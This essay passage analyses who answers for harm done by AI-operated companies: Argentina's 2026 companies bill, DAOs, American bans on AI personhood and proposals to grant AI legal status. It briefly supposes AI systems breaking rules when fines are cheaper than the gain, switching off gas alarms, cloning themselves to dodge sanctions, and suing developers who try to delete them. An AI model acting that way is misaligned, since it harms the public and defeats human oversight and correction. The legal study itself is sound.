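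*Sarcuni* and *Samuels* show that a court will look for the people and companies behind the code, and that those who took an active part are the most exposed to liability. Neither court, however, decided after a trial that an investor must pay. This approach works because DAOs have token holders who can vote. But if Bayern's founder really had left, a court would find only her and the AI's developer.

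Registration changes the result. Since 2021, Wyoming has allowed a DAO to register as a kind of LLC, which gives its holders limited liability.

### Argentina's bill

Argentina's government has gone further than any American state in inviting AI-operated firms. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, announced the plan shortly before El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* reported it in early May 2026. He predicted that AI agents would account for 90% of the economy within ten years, and imagined a country of 50 million Argentines and 500 million AI agents that paid taxes there. Existing law was an obstacle because it requires a company to have identifiable members who are either humans or companies represented by humans.

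On 29 May Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace the whole of the 1972 companies law. The bill is more cautious than reports in newspapers around the world, which wrote about companies without humans. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a law firm's summary, distinguishes between a label for companies that use AI instead of staff and a new type of company for DAOs. The details below come from the government's draft of 28 May, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026).

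#### The "Automated" company

Under article 14, any type of company can be "Automated" if AI agents or autonomous algorithms run its business without employees or other human staff for ordinary operations. The company must state this in its articles of association and include the word *Automatizada* in its name. The label warns people who deal with the company, but it would not help those who don't, such as someone living near an ammonia tank it owns.

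An Automated company still needs at least one member and at least one administrator, the equivalent of a director. Under article 88, administrators can be human beings or companies. Under article 92, a company serving as administrator must appoint one human being to do the job permanently, and must answer for what that person does. A DAO cannot be an administrator.

Article 102 lets administrators use AI both to make decisions and to carry them out, but this does not reduce their liability or excuse them from configuring and supervising the system. The person who signs whatever the AI decides would therefore be no safer from liability in Argentina than in Delaware. But administrators are liable only if they were at fault, and the draft protects honest, well-informed business decisions.

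Article 14 also makes the company pay, out of its own assets, for harm caused by its AI, and it does not mention fault. If courts read it literally, a company would be liable even if it had been careful and its program still went wrong. American tort law leaves a gap in such cases, so on this point the ammonia victims might have a stronger claim in Argentina.

They might have more trouble collecting. Under the draft, the company needs no insurance, its members can set its capital at any amount, and members normally risk only what they have agreed to put in. A judge can pierce the veil if someone uses the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof of fraud, but under the draft, judges should do this sparingly.

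#### The DAO form

Articles 258 to 265 create a separate type of company for DAOs. Its rules can be in its code, and tokens can represent its shares. A company that only uses a blockchain to keep records does not qualify. The code must prevent anyone whose identity has not been checked from acquiring tokens. If it does not, the registry can cancel the company's registration.

At least one human must be the DAO's legal representative and act for it whenever the law requires a person. The article mentions only representation, and article 258 lets the DAO run wholly or partly by itself, though some lawyers take the requirement to mean that humans must also administer it.

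Another person, the promoter, signs the founding document and registers the DAO. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) points out that the promoter has unlimited liability. But that liability covers only the obligations taken on to set up the DAO. Once the DAO is registered, it takes over those obligations and the promoter is free of them. The promoter would not be liable as promoter for harm the DAO did later.

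| | "Automated" company | DAO |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A label that any type of company can adopt | A separate type of company |
| What makes the decisions | Administrators, who may use AI | The code, the token holders, or both |
| Which human being it must have | An administrator, or the person appointed by a company that serves as one | A legal representative, and a promoter to set it up if a human being does so |
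| Who pays for harm | The company, from its own assets | The DAO, from its own assets |
| When the named people also pay | Administrators pay if they were at fault, including in supervising the AI | The representative pays for intentional harm, abuse of power, or breaking the law, the DAO's rules or its instructions |

Article 264 could hinder the investigation of an accident, because officials need a court order to inspect parts of the code that are trade secrets or intellectual property. The DAO's records must at least let the public verify its finances, but a list of payments would not show why a program had switched off an alarm.

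The draft does not let AI agents own a company with no shareholders, though The Next Web reported that they could. It defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to a business, and it does not make AI a person. But it does allow one single-member company to own another, so the nearest human owner could be several companies away.

#### Milei and his critics

President Javier Milei argues that limited liability is a precondition for AI firms. He has compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, whose ordinary investors risked only the money they had put in. He has a point, because few people would start a business that makes its own decisions if they might lose their homes over a decision they never saw. But because those decisions are unpredictable, the business is also more dangerous to other people, who would have to bear any losses it could not pay for.

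Milei also says that a legal category would make AI firms easier to regulate. A regulator would have a registered company to investigate, rather than a program hidden inside another business. This argument is stronger, provided the regulator can use the registry to find a person and not just a name and an electronic address.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that removing the accountable human creates the kind of gap that company law is supposed to prevent. He reminded Milei that the Dutch East India Company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. His objection is to giving AI rights of its own, which this bill does not do.

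Other critics worried about impunity. El Cronista asked who would go to prison, or pay, if an AI committed fraud or bankrupted the company. Under the draft, the administrator would go to prison if she was guilty of a crime. If she had supervised the AI honestly, she would not be guilty, and the company could then lose only its own assets.

Sturzenegger defended the plan before a Senate committee on 24 June, saying there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). That may be true of the software, but the argument leaves out the people who would choose this kind of company because nobody could easily hold them responsible.

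#### The August concession

The bill then stalled until the committee took it up again on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, in *Senado*). Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) describes a sharp exchange, on or shortly before 12 August, between the government's leader in the Senate and a prominent critic of the bill. The Automated company was among the bill's most disputed parts.

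On 19 August Bullrich gave way, at least in public, telling the committee that the government and some other parties were considering much firmer responsibility for automated companies, "with physical people responsible". In its headline, iProfesional called this a retreat from companies without human participation (*El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana*, 2026).

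It may be a smaller retreat than it sounds. Bullrich also said the administrators should include at least one legal person (a company) with enough expertise to control automated systems. iProfesional explained that either a human or a company could be answerable. It added that the original bill had no such requirement, but the May draft already required an administrator, and a human behind any company that took the job.

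Suppose the cold-storage company moved to Argentina and registered as Automated, with $10 million, and its administrator was a second company with $1,000. After the leak, the second company's promise to answer for the first would be worth $1,000 to the neighbours, and a judge could not send the second company to prison. The human it had appointed would matter far more, because she could be questioned, sued or prosecuted.

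The effect of the concession therefore depends on what happens to article 92. If senators keep it and add Bullrich's expertise requirement, the bill will be somewhat stricter than before. If they replace it with a rule that any qualified company can satisfy, the law will no longer require a human being. The draft also has a loophole that Bullrich's proposal would not close. It bars DAOs from serving as administrators but does not bar Automated companies, so one Automated company could administer another.

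A separate bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, is much clearer. It would make every automated company appoint a person living in Argentina who is responsible for the system's lawful operation. If the post stayed vacant for more than 30 days, the administrators and members who tolerated this would become personally liable for obligations that arose during the vacancy. All automated companies would have to keep records that let a court reconstruct important automated decisions, and larger or riskier ones would also need insurance. If a DAO operated anonymously, the people who actually governed it or profited from it would owe its debts.

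This bill addresses both weaknesses of the government's version by requiring a named person and insurance. The 30-day rule is particularly sensible because it gives the owners a reason to replace someone who leaves. But one person in Buenos Aires could still accept the post at hundreds of companies, as the directors on Sark did, and the bill leaves regulators to decide how much insurance is enough.

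At the end of August, the government was still negotiating changes to its bill to win votes, according to *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (Beraza, 2026). The full Senate was not due to consider the bill before the second week of September. It is unclear whether the Senate has voted since, or what wording it has agreed on.

### Which sanctions still work?

An AI cannot fear prison or losing its savings, as a human director may, but it may still respond to a fine if it is instructed to maximise profit.

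An AI running a company might respond too precisely to the threat of a fine. Suppose it expects to gain $1 million from breaking a rule and estimates a 5% chance of a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so an AI that cared only about profit would break the rule every time. Many human managers would refuse, because they think it wrong or do not want to explain it to their families. Developers can try to train AI to obey the law regardless of profit, but a court cannot assume that they have succeeded.

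Sanctions that take something away, such as compensation, dissolution or an order to switch off the AI, rely least on fear. Dissolution removes the company's right to own property and make contracts, but it does not delete the program, which could keep spending any cryptocurrency it controlled. Switching off the AI, a form of incapacitation, would be the surest way to stop an AI-operated firm.

| Sanction | Human directors supervise the AI | A human director signs what the AI decides | No human owns or directs the company |
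|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | Work up to the company's assets | Work up to the company's assets, plus whatever the director owns if she is liable | Work up to the company's assets, if anyone can find them |
| Fines | Deter if they are large enough and the company can pay | Deter the owners, but hardly affect a director who is paid only to sign | Deter only if the AI is built to avoid losses |
| Jail for officers | Works if an officer is guilty | Falls on the director who signed, who may have known too little to be guilty | Has nobody to reach, unless the founder or someone at the developer committed a crime |
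| Reputation | Matters to the company and its directors | Matters to the company, but less to a director nobody has heard of | Matters only while the company needs to keep its name |
| Directors' duties | Work, though courts rarely make directors pay | Are easy to breach, but a claim is worth only what the director and any insurer can pay | Do not work, because there is no director |
| Dissolution | Works, but may hurt innocent employees | Works until the owners register another company | Ends the company, but not the program |
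| Shutting off the AI | Works, and people may be able to take over | Works, but the business may stop | Works best, if officials can reach every copy |

When a company with no human in charge causes harm, the most useful defendants may be outside it, such as the founder who chose its instructions and then left, the developer who supplied the model, or the data centre that is probably still charging someone to run it. A legislature that wants to allow such companies could make one of these parties liable for the harm, or require the company to hold enough insurance before it starts operating.

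## Would making the AI itself a legal person improve accountability?

If an AI program were itself a legal person, it would own money in its own name and owe duties to other people, who could sue it directly. Its debts would follow it from one customer to the next. In an AI-operated firm, by contrast, the legal person is the company, which owns or rents the program. The company would still owe its old debts if it replaced the program with a competing one.

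If the maintenance program were a legal person, the cold-storage company's neighbours could sue it as well as the company and the developer. Whether that would help them depends on how much the program owned and whether suing anyone else became harder.

People who want AI personhood for the sake of accountability generally mean something like a company's legal status. Others argue for personhood because an AI may one day be conscious and deserve rights for its own sake, but a court could not use that argument to decide who should pay for harm such as a gas leak.

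### Europe's "electronic persons"

In 1992 the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee. The question of legal personhood for AI stayed mostly academic until February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider a special legal status for robots. The most advanced ones might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. Chesterman calls both this proposal and Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a robot named Sophia that year publicity stunts. That is a little harsh on the Parliament, which had listed the idea as a long-term option alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

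In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics published an open letter urging the Commission to reject the idea. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that companies were a poor model, because a company has people who represent and direct it. Some signatories suspected manufacturers of looking for a way to avoid paying.

The Commission never proposed the new status. In 2019 a group of experts advising it concluded that robots did not need to be legal persons, because existing people and companies could be held liable for the harm. The Parliament came to agree in October 2020, when it asked for a liability law based on the premise that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU has since focused on making those people and companies easier to sue, mainly through its revised Product Liability Directive.

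### American bans

No American state treats AI as a person, but by September 2026 legislators in 12 states had introduced bills to rule out AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Four of the bills have become law.

| State | What the measure does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment | Law since 2022 |
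| North Dakota | Denies personhood to AI | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Stops government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the general definition of a person | Signed in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would rule out AI personhood | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026; does not appear to have become law |
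| Ohio | Would also declare AI nonsentient and stop it from marrying, owning property or managing a company | Stalled in committee; lapses at the end of the year |
| Missouri | Two bills, one of which would also declare AI non-sentient | Do not appear to have become law |

The early laws had little to do with AI. The sponsor of Idaho's law was mainly worried about environmentalists and animal rights campaigners, who had won personhood for rivers elsewhere and wanted it for chimpanzees. The same worry seems to have motivated Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2286*, which lists AI with weather, plants and "an astronomical object". Newer bills are about chatbots. Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, has said that only human beings are made in the image of God, and that a donkey able to speak would still not be a human. His bill would "declare artificial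 intelligence systems nonsentient", as would Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*.

The bans are popular with legislators. Tennessee's passed by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House (AI Law Wiki, *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026), and the governor signed it soon afterwards (AI Law Wiki, *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, 2026). Kentucky may follow. A Democratic legislator there wants to establish that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

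For now these laws change very little, because AI had no legal personhood before they passed. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that they close the question permanently. That is too strong, because a later legislature can repeal them. But whatever one thinks of personhood, it is odd for a law to declare AI nonsentient, because legislators cannot decide by vote whether AI is in fact sentient.

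There is also an obvious way around the bans. Forrest and Caravello point out in *The Personhood Predicament* that someone could set up a company whose only asset was an AI model and let the model act through it. Ohio's bill would make this harder by barring AI from serving as an officer, director or manager. It would also make the owner or user who directed an AI responsible for any harm it caused. That rule would help the ammonia victims more than the ban on personhood would, although the user in their case is a company with only $10 million.

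### The program that outlives its owner

Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could make an AI a legal person, but that none has to and none should for now. His practical objection is that people can trace a company's decisions to human beings, whereas an AI's decisions may be opaque even to its makers. Making the AI a person would also help those makers avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, for example, the manufacturer could tell victims to seek compensation from the car, which would own nothing. His moral objection is that he sees no evidence that any AI is conscious. He would rather require traceable code, strict duties of supervision and financial security, and reconsider personhood if AI changes.

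Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, take a different approach in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. Like Kurki, they see personhood as a bundle, and they would grant its parts as needed, so that an AI might be open to punishment without having a vote. They imagine a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died, leaving anyone it then harms with nobody to sue.

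Leibo and colleagues use ships as their precedent. When a shipowner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. A court could likewise seize an AI's money and "arrest" its software. It would be simpler to require every AI to have a sponsor, either a human or a company, who is answerable for it. Leibo and colleagues reply that sponsors can die or disappear, or can argue that they could not have foreseen what the program did. Death and disappearance are real problems, but lack of foresight is not, because a legislature can make sponsors liable whether or not they foresaw the harm.

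Lawsuits against ships support AI personhood less than its advocates would like. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that suing a ship lets a court deal with property when the owner is missing or unknown, without making the ship a person. The United States once sued 422 casks of wine, though nobody thought the casks had broken a duty. A court could deal with an ownerless program in the same way if a statute let it seize the program's funds and shut down its servers.

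Leibo and colleagues also suggest that AI agents should have to register, with capital or insurance behind them, before they can do business, and that courts should be able to cancel the registration. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose almost any rights for AI because they expect each one to lead to more until humans lose control. Yet they too want AI systems to be registered, with a human in control of each one. Both sides could therefore support registration. Like cars, AI systems could be registered without being legal persons.

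### Something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) pursue a more ambitious aim, preventing violent conflict between humans and very capable AIs whose goals differ from ours. At present an AI company can delete or retrain such a system whenever it likes. A fine or a prison term cannot make the system worse off than it already expects to be, so threatening one does not deter it. If the system could own property, enforce contracts and sue people who harmed it, it would have something to lose, and courts could take away more or less of that depending on the offence.

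They support this with a game. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking earns more whatever the other side does, so both attack, although both would do better if neither did. Adding contracts allows a long series of small trades, each worth 3 points to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 points it could get from a successful surprise attack.

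The numbers are only illustrative, and the model leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed before peace is better than attacking, but this is true only if the impatience is slight. If each side valued every trade 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades would be worth only 3,000 points, and attacking would again be better. They acknowledge that even without impatience, a side that expects an attack does best to attack first. For trade to keep the peace, people must also have something the AI wants to buy.

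The argument that legal personhood would improve accountability depends on the assumption that the AI has lasting goals of its own and needs resources to pursue them. The cold-storage company's maintenance program, for example, seems to have no use for money. AI Frontiers, which opposes the bans, accepts that much more work is needed to find out whether legal incentives would change how an AI behaves, and suggests first trying narrow forms of legal status on a small scale.

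These rights would also limit what a developer could do. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs no right to copy or improve themselves or to keep their activities private, and would let the law require AIs to log their use of computing power. But they would let an AI sue someone who deliberately destroyed it. A developer that wanted to delete a dangerous model might then face a lawsuit from the model when speed mattered most.

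### Two companies and an AI

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes that an AI act through an operating company with a narrow purpose, owned by a holding company that humans control. This would not require a new kind of legal person. Brensing argues that because we do not know whether advanced AI will be conscious or how much harm it might do, it is better to build an institution now that people can inspect and, if necessary, dismantle. A trial using limited companies in the EU is in preparation.

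The legal persons here are two companies, despite the article's subtitle, *Legal Personhood as Functional Instrument*, so the arrangement is closer to an AI-operated firm with a parent company. Brensing relies on the holding company for "ultimate human liability". But limited liability would normally protect the holding company, so the ammonia victims would need a rule that made it liable, and it would need enough money to pay.

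### Which program is the defendant?

Penalties work on a company because they reach people who want to keep their money, jobs and freedom. Boeing, for example, can feel shame only through people such as its chief executive. An AI that was itself a legal person would have nobody inside it, so a penalty would have to work on the program directly.

A court would first have to decide what counts as the legal person. Suppose a maintenance program runs in 100 warehouses, and one copy silences an alarm. The defendant could be the model file that all the copies share, or the one copy that silenced the alarm, together with its memory and tools. Leibo and colleagues prefer something like the second, because a lasting agent with a history is easier to hold to its obligations. But then the other 99 copies would owe nothing, though they have the same fault. If the model file were the person, one warehouse's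 accident could use up the money meant for accidents at all the others.

Updates raise the same difficulty. By the time of the trial, the developer may have replaced the model twice. A company remains the same legal person after its whole staff has left because its registration continues, and a government could similarly give each AI a permanent registration number. That would settle who owed the debt, but the court might still punish a different program from the one that made the mistake.

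Copying also makes penalties easy to escape. Leibo and colleagues compare an AI that clones itself and registers under a new name to a "phoenix company", which closes to avoid its debts and reopens as another company. People can't easily take on a new identity this way, because their fingerprints and friends are hard to change. A registrar would have to make it hard for AIs, for example by requiring a large deposit for each new identity and checking whether an applicant was a copy of a program under sanction.

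Even if a court identified the right program, most penalties would be weak. A fine matters only to an AI that has a use for money, and the developer has a large influence over whether it does. Pausing a program for five years deprives it of nothing unless it had something to do in that time. Retraining could be very effective, since it might remove the fault from every copy, and so could deletion if no copies survived. But courts can already order a company to retrain or delete a model it owns.

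### A defendant with $1 million

Scherer (2016), who later objected to Bayern's company without members, made a cautious case for AI personhood in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)*. He noted that makers cannot predict what an AI will learn after they sell it. If they are strictly liable for whatever it does, they may restrict its ability to learn, and lose much of what makes it useful. Treating the AI as a separate person, with a limit on what its makers and owners could owe, would remove their fear of liability. But that fear also gives makers a reason to make the AI safe.

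Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has its program running in 100 warehouses, each with a 1% chance every year of an $80 million leak. The expected harm is $80 million a year. For $5 million a year, the developer could prevent the leaks by blocking the program from switching off gas alarms. If the developer were liable for all the harm, it would pay for the block.

Now suppose that each copy is a legal person, that the developer gives each one $1 million and replaces whatever it loses, and that only the copy is liable. After a leak, the neighbours would share $1 million, or 1.25 cents per dollar lost. The developer would lose about $1 million a year on average, so the $5 million block would no longer be worth buying.

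| Who is liable | What the neighbours can collect after a single leak | Developer's expected yearly loss without the block | Does it buy the block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $80 million | $80 million | Yes |
| One AI person that runs all 100 warehouses and has $100 million | $80 million | About $56 million | Yes |
| 100 AI persons with $1 million each | $1 million | $1 million | No |
| 100 AI persons with $1 million each, and the developer for the rest | $80 million | $80 million | Yes |

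The second and third arrangements set aside the same $100 million in total. Dividing it among 100 persons leaves the neighbours unpaid, as with Carlton's taxi companies. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), a recent paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes this point about AI. Zucca argues that AI persons would cost almost nothing to create, so their owners could split any activity among as many as they liked, making a capital requirement for each one ineffective.

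A developer can already do something similar with a subsidiary, but a court can pierce the corporate veil and hold the parent liable. An AI person might have no shareholders, so a court would have no owner to hold liable in this way. The developer would benefit only if the AI's liability replaced the developer's own. Personhood would not cancel a claim against the developer for negligent design or a defective product unless a legislature or court decided it did. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that lawmakers and legal experts worry about companies escaping responsibility in this way.

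### What would be left for personhood to do?

Compulsory insurance and capital could fill much of the gap, but they work less well for AI than for taxis because the 100 copies share one model. If a bad update caused ten leaks in one night, the harm would be $800 million, and the ten AI persons responsible would have $10 million between them. Insurers count on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time, but a shared fault could cause many accidents at once. Zucca also criticises the standard that insurance regulators use, which requires a firm to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving. A shared failure with a 0.1% chance could fall outside that standard, so preventing it might not reduce the capital a firm must hold.

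According to Legal Theory Blog's summary of the paper, Zucca would add together the liability of all AI persons under common control. Developers would be liable for harm caused by defects in their models and would have to hold capital to pay for it. They would need to bear nearly all of the loss that deployers could not pay, and the full harm if nobody could observe their safety work. By comparison, banks that package loans and sell them to investors must keep at least 5% of the risk, though that rule has a different purpose.

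With those rules in place, the ammonia victims would probably get their money. But it would come from the developer and the insurers, and a legislature can make both pay without making the program a person. Britain has done this for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 statute, the insurer has to compensate the victims if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and the car has no legal status of its own.

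Under current tort law, a careful company can owe nothing when its program fails. Making the program a legal person could help close this gap, because the program could then be an employee and the company would be vicariously liable for its mistakes. But companies would probably describe the program in contracts as an independent contractor, since those who hire contractors are usually not liable for their torts. Diamantis's plan to treat algorithms as employees would close the gap more directly.

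Only the argument about incentives depends on the AI owning something. Insurance compensates the victims of an AI that has its own goals and that nobody can reliably control, but it gives the AI no reason to behave better. Owning property might give it one, if Salib and Goldstein are right about how such a system would reason. That possibility is the best argument against permanently banning AI personhood. Even then, the developer would have to remain liable alongside the AI, because otherwise developers could reduce what they owed by building systems they could not control.
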